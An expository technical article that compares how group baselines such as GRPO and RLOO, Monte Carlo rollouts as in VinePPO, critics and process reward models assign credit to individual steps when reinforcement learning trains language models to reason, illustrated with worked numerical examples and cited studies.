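# How critics, group baselines, Monte Carlo rollouts and process rewards assign credit to reasoning steps

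## What it means for a reasoning step to cause a wrong answer

In reinforcement learning, credit assignment is the problem of dividing a reward among the actions that led to it. This is hard when the reward comes late. A chess player may lose at move sixty because of a mistake at move twenty. Training language models to reason raises the same problem on a larger scale. Developers give a model problems with checkable answers, let it write out its reasoning, and reward the attempts that end correctly. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models. It gives about 23,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) as the average length of DeepSeek-R1's responses to problems from the 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Each response receives a single reward, 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

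Researchers use four families of methods to try to get more information from a response's reward. Group baselines compare the reward with the average over several attempts at the same problem. Monte Carlo methods restart the model from points inside a response and count how often it succeeds. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict success from any point. Process reward models score each step and are often trained on automatic labels. Whether any of these methods finds the step at fault depends on the definition of "at fault", and the literature uses several that can give different answers for the same response.

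### Prefixes, values and advantages

A language model writes one token at a time, and reinforcement learning treats each token as an action. The state is the prefix, which consists of the problem and everything the model has written so far. Writing a token appends it to the prefix, so the only randomness between one state and the next is the model's choice of token. Every token except the last gets a reward of 0, and the last token's reward is set by a program that compares the final answer with the known solution. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem this way, and most of the field uses a similar setup.

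Training then follows the policy gradient, a rule for changing the model's parameters $\theta$ so that it earns more reward on average:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $a_t$ after prefix $s_t$, and the gradient of its logarithm is the direction in parameter space that makes the token more likely. The advantage $A$ multiplies this gradient, so the update makes the token more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if $A$ is negative.

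The simplest multiplier is the outcome reward itself. A correct response makes all of its tokens more likely, and a wrong response has no effect because its multiplier is 0. Subtracting a baseline, such as the model's usual success rate on the problem, gives wrong responses a negative multiplier but does not change the average update. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0, and any baseline that does not depend on the chosen token drops out of the expectation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that, for the same reason, a baseline averaged over several responses keeps the estimate exactly unbiased if each response's reward is left out of its own baseline.

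Reward minus baseline is therefore already right on average, for every token. Its weakness is noise. A good line early in a response gets a negative multiplier whenever something later goes wrong, and only a very large number of samples will average that bad luck away. To remove it directly one needs the value of a prefix, $V(s)$: the probability that the current model, continuing from $s$, reaches a correct answer. Since no reward arrives before the end, the advantage of a token is simply the change in value that it brings about:

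$$A(s_t,a_t) = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

A step is a contiguous piece of a response that counts as one unit of reasoning, such as a line of a derivation. Its value change is the value after it minus the value before it, the same formula as for a single token. The formula also covers the last token if we define the value of a finished response as its reward, 1 or 0.

The value of a prefix is the average reward over everything the model might write next, so the changes in value average to zero over the steps it might take. A positive change means that a step is better than what this model typically does at that point, though it may still be a bad one. The changes along one response add up to its reward minus the value at the start, because the intermediate values cancel.

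Suppose a model solves a problem in half of its attempts, and one of its failed attempts has five steps. Step 1 restates the problem. Step 2 picks a promising approach. Step 3 drops a minus sign, step 4 continues correctly from the wrong expression, and step 5 states the wrong answer.

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value afterwards | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
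| Value change | | 0 | +0.10 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.10 |

The changes sum to −0.50, which is the reward of 0 minus the starting value of 0.50. After step 3 the model still has a one in ten chance of reaching the right answer, because some continuations go back and find the missing sign, but step 5 reduces that chance to zero.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed attempts by the model Qwen3-4B at problems from the 2026 AIME, cut each attempt at ten equally spaced points, and sampled 16 continuations from each point. In the attempts the paper shows, the success rate is high at the early cuts, then drops sharply and stays low. Long stretches with little change are also normal. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated how much each step changed the chance of success on a set of competition problems, and found that most steps had little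 or no effect.

### Three meanings of "the step that failed"

The five-step response clearly fails at step 3. That step meets each of the definitions in use, though for different reasons.

Under the definition that follows directly from the training rule, the step that causes a wrong answer is the one with the largest drop in value. Here that is step 3, which lost 0.50, more than any other step. This definition depends only on how a step changes the model's chances of success, not on whether its mathematics is correct.

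Human graders usually look for the first invalid step, meaning the earliest step that is wrong when judged on its own. *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark for finding errors in mathematical solutions, counts four kinds of error: wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justifications. The task is to find only the earliest error, because later steps are hard to judge. For instance, step 4 of the example follows soundly from a false premise, so graders could reasonably call it right or wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) builds a formal rule on the same idea, that once a prefix contains an error, every extension of it counts as erroneous, even if the value later recovers.

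Recoverability gives a third definition. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, define what they call the PIT step. For each point in a wrong response, take the highest value at that point or any later one:

$$V^*_t = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$$

The PIT step is the first step after which $V^*_t$ is 0.1 or less, provided the response started above that level. Taking the maximum over later points means that a temporary dip does not count. In the example, $V^*$ falls from 0.60 after step 2 to exactly the threshold of 0.10 after step 3, so step 3 is the PIT step. With a threshold of 0.05, the PIT step would be step 5, where the model writes down its wrong answer. Some wrong responses have no PIT step, either because the problem was too hard for the model from the start or because the reasoning was still recoverable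 at its last prefix and the model answered wrongly anyway.

These definitions can pick out different steps in the same solution. Suppose a model has to count arrangements of coloured tiles and solves such problems 60% of the time. In step 1 it writes that 7 × 8 is 54, and its chance of success falls to 0.50. In step 2 it corrects the product to 56, and the chance returns to 0.60. In step 3 it decides to list the remaining cases by hand, which is valid but long and easy to get wrong, and the chance falls to 0.25. In step 4 it skips a case, and the chance falls to 0.05. Step 5 gives a wrong total. The first invalid step is step 1, although step 2 reverses its effect. The largest negative value change is at step 3, which contains no false statement, and the PIT step is step 4.

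Models correct their own errors often enough to matter when assigning credit. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes inserting errors into models' written reasoning, after which the models often still gave the correct final answer. They may have disregarded the written reasoning rather than corrected it, so the experiments include a variant that hides the problem and leaves only the corrupted reasoning, to distinguish the two explanations. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) studied errors that a model made on its own. They restarted a 7-billion-parameter model from points inside its failed programming attempts and used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to judge where each attempt had first gone wrong. At least one of four continuations succeeded 28.7% of the time from prefixes that stopped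 before the error, and 16.3% of the time from prefixes that already contained it. The comparison is rough because the prefixes also differ in length and the judge can be mistaken, but an invalid step clearly does not always lead to failure.

An invalid step can also be harmless because the model was already likely to fail. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) samples new continuations from the last valid point before a failure begins. Some failures are recoverable from that point, while others persist whatever the model writes next. In the persistent cases, the value was probably close to zero before the error, so the error could barely lower it. A method that looks for drops in value will therefore miss the error, even though a grader would mark it wrong.

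The right definition depends on the purpose. The policy gradient should use the value change. A teacher or a system that checks proofs needs the first invalid step. The PIT step suits someone who wants to know how much of a failed attempt is worth keeping. Problems arise when a method is trained on one definition and evaluated on another.

### Credit depends on who continues, and how

The value of a prefix depends on the model that continues it. If a much stronger model, one that spots the missing sign nearly every time, continues the response above, its chance of success might be 0.95 both before and after step 3. The value change of step 3 is then 0, and by this measure the response has no damaging step. A very weak model, which fails from both prefixes, also gives a value change of 0. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes both cases. The continuing model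 has to be strong enough to succeed more often after a sound step and weak enough to fail more often after a bad one.

The identity of the model is one setting among several. The randomness of sampling, the limit on length and the checker all affect the result. A checker that looks only at the final answer will also count a continuation that reaches it through an invalid argument, a caveat that Subhnil and colleagues attach to their own labels. Zhang's survey collects these choices into a continuation protocol, written $\rho$, and defines the credit of a step $a$ as a contrast between it and an alternative $a'$:

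$$\Delta(q;\rho) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(a) - R(a') \mid \text{same state before the step},\ a' \sim q,\ \rho\big]$$

$R(a)$ is the reward when the response continues from $a$, and $q$ is the distribution over alternative steps. If $q$ is the model's own distribution over next steps, the contrast is the ordinary advantage, which is −0.50 for step 3. If the alternative is always the same line with its minus sign restored, and the model succeeds from there 80% of the time, the contrast is 0.10 − 0.80 = −0.70. Both values are correct, but they compare step 3 with different alternatives.

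There is more than one way to measure what would have happened if the model had not written a particular sentence. *Thought Branches* (2025) measures a sentence's importance by resampling the reasoning from that point and keeping the cases in which the new sentence means something different. Models often bring the deleted idea back a few sentences later, so the measured effect can be small even if the idea was essential. A second measure in the paper requires the idea to be absent from the whole trace.

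Once the alternative and the protocol are fixed, the contrast can in principle be measured. Zhang proves this in a result the survey calls restored-state identification. An experimenter restores the same state before the step, runs both the actual step and the alternative from it, and applies the same continuation policy, length limit, checker and treatment of randomness to both. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of the contrast. Restoring the state is the difficult part, and a companion result shows what can go wrong without it. In its example, a hidden coin flip determines the model's action, and the reward is always 1. The record doesn't show what reward the other action would have received, so it looks the same whether action 1 would have done better or worse than action 0 across both outcomes of the coin. Even the sign of the credit therefore can't be recovered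 from the text, the action and the reward.

Mathematical reasoning is a favourable case here, since the visible text is very nearly the whole state and an experimenter can feed any prefix back into the model. The small difference can still change credit estimates. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) compared re-feeding the text with resuming from the model's stored internal state from the original generation, on grade-school problems and at tokens where the model had been close to choosing another word. Two identical runs from the stored state, with the same random seeds, disagreed on whether credit was positive, zero or negative at 9% to 23% of the tokens that counted. Re-feeding the text added 14 to 28 percentage points of disagreement. Most of this added disagreement came from estimates moving to or from zero, with no detectable bias in either direction, and it vanished when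 the software's arithmetic did not depend on how requests were batched. Averages over many steps are therefore mostly safe, but a handful of continuations is not enough to support a claim about one particular token.

The credit described so far comes from interventions, which rerun the model. Critics and process reward models instead read a prefix and output a number. Zhang classes them as predictive proxies unless they have been calibrated against real continuations or interventions. If a critic outputs 0.60 before step 3 of the example and 0.10 after it, its forecast is accurate, but it could have produced that forecast because similar responses tend to fail. The forecast can still be useful for training, though it is weaker evidence that step 3 caused the failure than a set of continuations from before and after the step.

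### What good credit would look like, and its price

For the five-step response, the target is the bottom row of the table. A good method gives step 3 a large negative number and leaves steps 1 and 4 at about zero. It gives step 2 a small positive number even though the response failed, and blames step 5 only for the final drop of 0.10. If step 2 gets some of the blame, the update makes a promising approach less likely next time, and if step 3 gets too little, the update does little to discourage the error. *InT* (2026) points out that even perfect credit assignment is limited, because a negative advantage marks a step as worse than average but doesn't show what should replace it.

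The outcome reward gives only the total of −0.50, and only if the starting value is known. Every method of splitting that total among the steps requires extra work. The most direct method is to sample continuations. The value after step 5 needs no sampling because the response has already been graded, but the other five values need 16 continuations each, which makes 80 for one wrong answer. Five steps is also very short for a response. In the failed attempts that *InT* examined, more than 60% of first errors came after the 50th step, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

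A critic avoids the extra text but needs memory, which Kazemnejad and colleagues put at 112 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model. Its forecasts may also be wrong without anyone noticing during training. A process reward model needs labelled steps. Human labels are expensive, and automatic ones usually require generating continuations again. The least demanding method samples several responses to the same problem, subtracts their average reward from each response's reward, and gives the result to every token in that response. If half of the responses are correct, all five steps here receive −0.50, including the one that helped.

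## Group baselines give every step the same blame

The simplest group baseline is the average reward $\bar r$ of $G$ responses to the same problem. Response $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the centred advantage $r_i - \bar r$.

The best-known version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used to train DeepSeek-R1. It also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\sigma_r$:

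$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, compares each response only with the others in its group:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

The second equality follows from simple algebra. RLOO is the reward minus the group mean, scaled up by a constant that makes the estimate exactly unbiased.

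Suppose the five-step wrong response from the running example belongs to a group of 8 in which 4 responses are correct. The mean is 0.5, so the centred advantage is −0.5. The standard deviation is also 0.5, so GRPO gives −1. RLOO compares the response with 4 successes among the 7 others and gives −0.571. Whichever formula applies, every token of all five steps gets the same number. That number also depends on how the other attempts went:

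| Correct responses among the 8 | Centred advantage of the wrong response | GRPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.125 | −0.378 | −0.143 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.571 |
| 7 | −0.875 | −2.646 | −1 |

Step 3 does the same damage in each row.

Several variants drop the standard deviation. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) drops it because dividing by it inflates rare successes. If a fraction $p$ of the group is correct, each correct response gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, so a single success gets 2.65 in a group of 8 and 7.94 in a group of 64. Without the division, neither could exceed 1. The original objective also divides by response length, which makes each token of a long response count for less. Dr. GRPO removes both divisions. DAPO replaces the division by response length with an average over all tokens in the group. It also uses dynamic sampling, which discards groups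 whose responses all have the same reward and samples new groups until the batch is full.

These changes don't seem to matter much for accuracy. *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on 4,000 mathematics problems and averaged its scores over eight benchmarks. The base model scored 30.2, compared with 39.6 after training with GRPO and 40.0 with Dr. GRPO. Both methods clearly improved the model, even though neither can distinguish one step of a response from another.

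### Why the method can't rank steps

In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove that every token in a response has the same advantage if the only reward comes at the end and later rewards are not discounted. From any position in response $i$, the reward still to come is $r_i$, and the baseline is one number for the whole group, so their difference doesn't depend on the position. The standard deviation and the leave-one-out constant don't depend on it either. Group methods can therefore rank responses against each other, but not the steps within a response.

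For rewards of 0 and 1, the update from one group takes a simple form. Let $\psi$ be the sum of the gradients of a response's token log-probabilities, that is, the direction that makes the whole response more likely. If $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct, the centred update is

$$\hat g = \frac{k}{G}\Big(1-\frac{k}{G}\Big)\big(\bar\psi_{\text{correct}} - \bar\psi_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

where the bars are averages over the correct and the wrong responses. Any information about steps has to come from this contrast. A larger group estimates the contrast more accurately, and Mishra and colleagues found that larger groups learned faster when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems. But the gradient contributions of the individual responses had an effective rank of about 2 whether the group had 2, 4 or 8 responses, so the extra responses added few new directions.

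### Right on average, wrong in the single case

Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, prove that the earlier result about baselines carries over to GRPO with large groups: uniform credit gives the right gradient on average. Take a prefix $s_t$ and a next token that leads to $s_{t+1}$. The average reward after that token is $V(s_{t+1})$, so the average centred multiplier is

$$V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_0) = \big[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big] + \big[V(s_t) - V(s_0)\big]$$

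The first bracket is the value change. The second depends only on the prefix, so it drops out of the expected gradient like any other baseline. GRPO's division multiplies the result by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate on the problem. This factor is 2 for a problem the model solves half the time and about 10 for one it solves 1% of the time. It changes the weight of each problem without changing the relative credit of the steps within it.

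In the running example, across many responses that begin with steps 1 and 2, 60% succeed and get +0.5, and 40% fail and get −0.5. The average is +0.10, which equals the value change of step 2. Among the responses that go on to step 3, only 10% succeed, and the average is −0.40. This differs from the true value change of −0.50 because the prefix before step 3 was already 0.10 better than the start. The same 0.10 is added to every alternative to step 3, so step 3 is still 0.50 below the average alternative.

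But the noise is large. It would take about 100 responses containing step 2 for their average to be two standard errors above zero, and a group of 8 might contain that step once. Every update also changes the probability of steps that have no effect. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) calls this gradient noise, because a token that contributes nothing to the reward still receives a multiplier that results from other tokens. Longer responses contain more such tokens, which fits Zhang's description of uniform credit as a crude approximation that works for shorter responses.

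Pang and Wang also tested whether outcome rewards alone can shape how a model reasons. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find inputs that a given string function turns into a given output. The model could work backwards through the function or guess whole strings. On new functions of the trained difficulty, it worked backwards in 85% of responses and was about 90% accurate. On three harder sets, it worked backwards in less than 50% of responses, and on functions that change the length of the string, accuracy fell to 6%. When Pang and Wang added training problems with exactly one valid input, the model worked backwards nearly twice as often on the harder sets, and its accuracy rose. They suggest that guessing earns less reward when there is only one solution, so the outcomes separate the two strategies more clearly. This is evidence that outcome rewards can favour one style of reasoning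 over another, though that is a much coarser distinction than identifying a single faulty step, such as a dropped minus sign.

### What cancels within a group

Some of the averaging happens inside a single update. Centred advantages add up to zero across a group, so anything that all the responses share gets no net push. Suppose all eight responses restate the problem in the same words. The four correct responses each push that sentence up by 0.5 and the four wrong ones each push it down by 0.5, so the net push is zero, which matches the value change of step 1. A promising approach that appears in three correct responses and one wrong one gets a net push of +1, and a sign error that appears in two wrong responses gets −1.

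Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, express this as a covariance. If $m_{i,u}$ measures how strongly response $i$ pushes the parameters in some direction $u$, the signal left over in that direction is

$$S_u = \sum_i A_i\,(m_{i,u} - \bar m_u)$$

A direction survives only if it is more common in correct responses than in wrong ones, or the reverse.

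Real responses seldom repeat a step word for word in the same place, so cancellation has to work between different contexts. For this to happen, raising a token's probability in one response must also raise it in another. Cheng and colleagues approximate this interaction using the model's last layer. When the same token $o$ occurs at positions $j$ and $k$, the strength of the interaction is the similarity of the model's internal states at the two positions, multiplied by $(1-\pi_j(o))(1-\pi_k(o))$, where $\pi_j(o)$ is the probability the model gave the token at position $j$. The interaction is strong when the model was uncertain about the token at both positions and weak when it was confident. Different tokens hardly interact. To check the formula, the researchers left selected tokens out of an update and measured the effect on another token's probability. Random tokens had raised that probability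 about 50% of the time, as expected by chance, while uncertain tokens identical to the measured one had raised it 75% of the time.

These interactions are strong enough to override a token's own advantage. Nearly half of all tokens changed probability in the opposite direction from what their response's reward implied, and the shares of tokens that rose and fell in probability were similar in correct and wrong responses. The pattern largely disappeared when the researchers trained on correct responses only. Those updates mostly reinforced formatting and stock phrases, while the full GRPO update put more weight on words central to the reasoning. Using Monte Carlo estimates, Cheng and colleagues also found that tokens that became more likely had higher average values than tokens that became less likely, in both correct and wrong responses. A uniform penalty therefore affects tokens differently,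 but a difference between the averages of two large sets of tokens doesn't show whether an update singles out the damaging step in any particular response.

*DaGRPO* (2025) argues that the same cancellation is a defect because it forces the model to ignore or unlearn valid patterns that also occur in wrong responses. This seems too strong. If a line is equally common in right and wrong responses, it should get about zero credit, and a net push of zero doesn't make the model unlearn it. The paper's formula does point to a real flaw in the original objective, which divides each advantage by the length of the response. Say a line occurs in a correct response of 500 tokens and a wrong one of 2,000. Its net push is 0.5/500 − 0.5/2,000, or +0.00075, so the line becomes more likely only because the wrong response was longer. Averaging over all tokens in the group removes this effect.

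### Shared openings as hidden step scores

When responses begin with exactly the same tokens, no approximation is necessary, because the model is in the same state at each shared token. The gradients there are identical, so only the sum of the multipliers matters. In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2025) use this fact to prove that GRPO makes the same update as an algorithm that scores each shared stretch of text by the average reward of the responses that pass through it. The proof assumes that the loss averages over all tokens in the group and that each batch is used for a single update.

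Suppose three of the eight responses share steps 1 and 2 word for word, and two of the three succeed. Their multipliers for those steps add up to 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. Scoring the shared opening by its success rate gives the same total: 3 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 0.5. The 2/3 is a Monte Carlo estimate of the opening's value from three rollouts already in the group, so it needs no extra sampling. Together, the three responses push the probability of step 2 up, although the failed response alone would have pushed it down.

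How much this helps depends on how much text the responses share. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. With groups of 6 responses, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no overlap, and with groups of 36, all 1,100 had some. However, two responses that share only their first word count as overlapping, so we can infer little from these figures about how many steps the hidden scores cover. The share of tokens in overlapping openings grew considerably during training as the model's responses became more alike. After the last shared token, each response goes back to a single multiplier. If the five-step response diverges from the others before step 3, then steps 3, 4 and 5 all get −0.5, and the equivalence doesn't help identify the error. Even where responses overlap, a success rate from two or three of them is a very noisy estimate of value.

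Some methods deliberately make responses overlap by sampling a group of them from the same chosen prefix. Samanta and colleagues do this and apply group advantages only to the text after the prefix.

### Correct steps in wrong responses

Wrong responses contain a lot of correct work. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) examined 3,000 incorrect responses collected during training. At least one correct step came before the first error in 88% of them, and on average 34% of the steps came before it. Blaming every step equally lowers the probability of all those correct steps along with the error.

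The researchers then tested whether these correct openings were useful. They sampled 32 responses to each of the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, cut the wrong ones just before their first error, and sampled 32 continuations from each cut. On 8 of the problems, all 32 original attempts had failed but at least one continuation succeeded. This doesn't show that the openings helped, because 32 continuations from each of up to 32 openings gave the model up to 1,024 more attempts at each problem. A model that succeeds once in 200 tries would fail all 32 original attempts 85% of the time, and would succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts more than 99% of the time, even if the openings were worthless. Comparing the continuations with 1,024 fresh attempts would have tested whether the openings helped.

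*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) provides more direct evidence of harm. It found that penalising wrong responses can make correct responses to the same problem less likely, or barely increase their likelihood. The paper's remedy reduces the penalty on the tokens in wrong responses that contribute most to this effect, and it improved GRPO's results in mathematics for models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) derives that the most harmful wrong responses are those to which the model assigned low probability and which resemble correct responses in its internal representations. These conditions are close to those under which Cheng and colleagues found that tokens interact. The interaction that cancels the blame on a common step can also spread blame to correct responses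 when nothing balances it.

The problem also affects models that search for information before answering, because GRPO penalises any useful searches in a failed response along with the wrong answer. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reduces the penalty for a search if it retrieves documents that correct responses to the same question also retrieved. Comparing responses in this way helps to judge individual steps, but only if at least one response in the group succeeded.

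Sullivan and Koller found that GRPO can fail to learn the best path when most paths with the same opening score badly. They trained GPT-2, a small model, to make four left-or-right choices. In the setting with the starkest result, one path earned +1, every other path with the same first move earned −1, and all paths with the opposite first move earned +0.7. With GRPO, the model produced the best path early in training but later stopped. Over the last 50 of 250 training steps, averaged over five runs, it produced that path 0% of the time, compared with 75% for a version of GRPO that divides the update for each shared opening by the number of responses that share it.

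Perfect step credit would not have prevented this failure, because the first move on the best path lowers the expected reward for a model that chooses at random. That move leads to an average reward of −0.75, against +0.7 for the alternative. GRPO assigned the correct credit for the current model and still led it away from the best answer. The modified version gives up the unbiased gradient, which requires common openings to count in proportion to how often they occur. The modified version beat ordinary GRPO in 15 of 20 benchmark comparisons on two small language models. Some of the differences were small, such as 37% against 33% on the 2024 AIME, where the margin of error was about 9 points.

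Correct steps lose probability in failed responses but gain it in successful ones, and on average the gains are larger. This averaging works best for common steps, which appear in both successful and failed responses within a group. It works less well for an unusual but promising approach. If step 2 occurs in only one of the eight responses and that response later drops a minus sign, the update contains little to offset the −0.5. The model may not sample the approach again for a long time, and each failure makes it less likely to.

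### Groups with identical rewards

If every response in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero, so no step gets any credit or blame, even if the responses include excellent openings and obvious blunders. With a success rate of $p$, a group of $G$ responses has identical rewards with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. In the running example, where the model solves half of its attempts, this happens in less than 1% of groups of 8. For a problem with a success rate of 0.01, all eight responses are wrong about 92% of the time, and even a group of 64 would be all wrong 53% of the time. Likewise, for a problem that the model solves 99% of the time, 92% of groups of 8 are all correct.

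The centred gradient is still right on average, because the occasional group with a success makes up for the groups that produce no gradient. But most of the text generated for very hard problems contributes nothing to training. On a set of hard problems in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts. Dynamic sampling keeps groups with no gradient from shrinking the useful part of each batch, but it can't recover anything from the groups it discards. Pang and Wang considered dynamic sampling crucial both early in training, when most attempts failed, and late, when most succeeded.

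Other methods make success more likely so that the rewards differ. *Max Out GRPO Signal* starts the model partway through a reference solution and trains only on the text the model adds. When every response in a group fails, *MulFeRL* gives the model written feedback on what went wrong and how to fix it, then lets it try again. This raised the average benchmark score from 39.6 with GRPO to 46.3. The model also had more information and more attempts than with GRPO, so the gain can't be attributed to better credit assignment alone. If some of the new attempts succeed and others fail, *MulFeRL* applies the ordinary GRPO update to them, again with the same multiplier for every token in a response.

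## Estimating the value of each step with branched rollouts

To estimate how a step affects the chance of success, an experimenter can have the model finish the problem several times from just before the step and several times from just after it, then compare the success rates. Each continuation is a rollout, and the success rate of the rollouts from a prefix (the response up to a given point) is that prefix's Monte Carlo value. Unlike a group baseline, this method can assign different credit to different steps of one response.

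The best-known training method of this kind is VinePPO, by Kazemnejad and colleagues. It is named after the "vine" variant of a 2015 algorithm, which restarted simulations from intermediate states. Few simulated environments allow such restarts, but they are easy with a language model because the state is text.

### How VinePPO works

VinePPO keeps PPO's training procedure and replaces only the critic's value estimates. The model first generates ordinary responses, eight per problem in the paper's experiments. The algorithm then processes each response as follows.

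1. A program cuts the response into steps. For the grade-school problems of the GSM8K dataset, each line is a step. For the competition problems of the MATH dataset, the program cuts at line breaks and punctuation outside formulas, and tries to split any step longer than 100 characters at a natural point such as an equals sign.
2. The current model receives the prefix at each step boundary and writes $K$ continuations, $\eta_1,\ldots,\eta_K$.
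3. The average reward of these continuations is the estimated value of the prefix:

$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k)$$

4. The estimated advantage of the step $a_t$ is its reward plus the value after it minus the value before it:

$$\hat A(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma\,\hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is 1. The reward $r$ is 0 for every step except the last, which receives the response's reward and has no value term after it. The formula therefore gives the value change defined earlier, with estimates in place of true values. Every token in a step gets the step's advantage. The PPO update uses only the original responses, not the continuations.

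One example in the paper asks for $g(4)$, given that $f(x) = 2x-3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5-4x$. The model's second step proposes computing $f(x)$ at $x = 4$, when it should look for the $x$ that makes $f(x)$ equal to 4. VinePPO gives this step an advantage of −0.6 and every later step 0. A group baseline would have penalised all of these steps equally.

### Training results on small models

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B with $K=9$. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy on both datasets with both models, ahead of PPO, GRPO and RLOO. It used the settings that the researchers had tuned for PPO, so the comparison between those two methods isolates the effect of the value estimates. On MATH, they also timed it:

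| | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per training step, PPO | 80 | 312 |
| Seconds per training step, VinePPO | 380 | 583 |
| Reduction in training steps needed to match PPO's best accuracy | 9 times | 2.8 times |
| Reduction in total time needed to match it | 3.0 times | 1.51 times |

The larger model's figures are consistent, because 2.8 times fewer steps, each taking 1.87 times as long, would cut the total time by a factor of about 1.5. I would put less weight on the smaller model's figure of 3.0, because nine times fewer steps, each taking 4.75 times as long, would cut the time by a factor of only 1.9.

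The researchers also trained the smaller model with $K$ set to 1, 3 and 9. Accuracy rose with $K$. Runs with more rollouts took longer per training step but reached a given accuracy sooner. Even small values of $K$ worked well.

This is early evidence from small models, with responses limited to 1,024 tokens. The timed comparison also covers only PPO. For the comparison with GRPO, the paper matched the number of training responses at 64 per problem but didn't count VinePPO's additional rollouts. GRPO might have done better if it had used the same computing time for larger groups.

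### How much noise nine rollouts leave

A rollout either succeeds or fails, so a value $V$ estimated from $K$ rollouts has a standard error of $\sqrt{V(1-V)/K}$. The standard error of a value change combines those of the two prefixes:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{before}}(1-V_{\text{before}}) + V_{\text{after}}(1-V_{\text{after}})}{K}}$$

With nine rollouts from each prefix, the running example looks like this:

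| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value change | 0 | +0.10 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Standard error, $K=9$ | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The dropped minus sign in step 3 is easy to detect. Its estimated change is negative almost 99% of the time, and it is the largest drop of the five about 83% of the time. The benefit of step 2 is harder to detect. With nine rollouts, its estimated change is negative about 25% of the time and exactly zero another 17%. $K$ would have to be about 196 for its rise of 0.10 to reach two standard errors.

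Averaging over many responses during training helps. With the group baseline, it took about 100 responses containing step 2 for their average multiplier to stand out from zero. With nine rollouts per prefix, about 22 would be enough. More importantly, VinePPO can start new rollouts from the exact wording of a step any number of times, whereas a model sampling freely may never write the same step twice.

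This advantage requires more rollouts than one might expect. With $K=1$, each value is 0 or 1 and the standard error for step 2 is 0.70. The group baseline's multiplier for a response containing step 2 varies by only 0.49, so a single rollout per prefix gives that step a noisier number than the group baseline, which assigns no step-level credit. At $K=3$ the standard error falls to 0.40. The good results that Kazemnejad and colleagues report for small $K$ are therefore a little surprising, at least for steps in the middle of the range.

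Neighbouring steps share a value estimate, so an error in it also affects both of their advantages. The value after step 2 is added when computing step 2's advantage and subtracted when computing step 3's. Suppose four of the nine rollouts from that prefix succeed, which gives an estimate of 0.44 instead of the true 0.60. If the other estimates are exact, step 2 gets −0.06 and step 3 gets −0.34. The error shifts 0.16 of the penalty from the bad step 3 to the good step 2 without changing their total.

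One of the paper's examples shows this pattern. The model is adding 2 to a fraction, and two consecutive lines of correct, routine algebra get −0.3 and +0.4. The paper comments that these steps affect the chance of success without being meaningfully wrong or insightful. That may be true, but unlucky rollouts from the boundary between the two steps could produce the same scores. If the true value were 0.9 throughout, nine rollouts would produce six or fewer successes about 5% of the time, and a response with many steps has many boundaries where this could happen.

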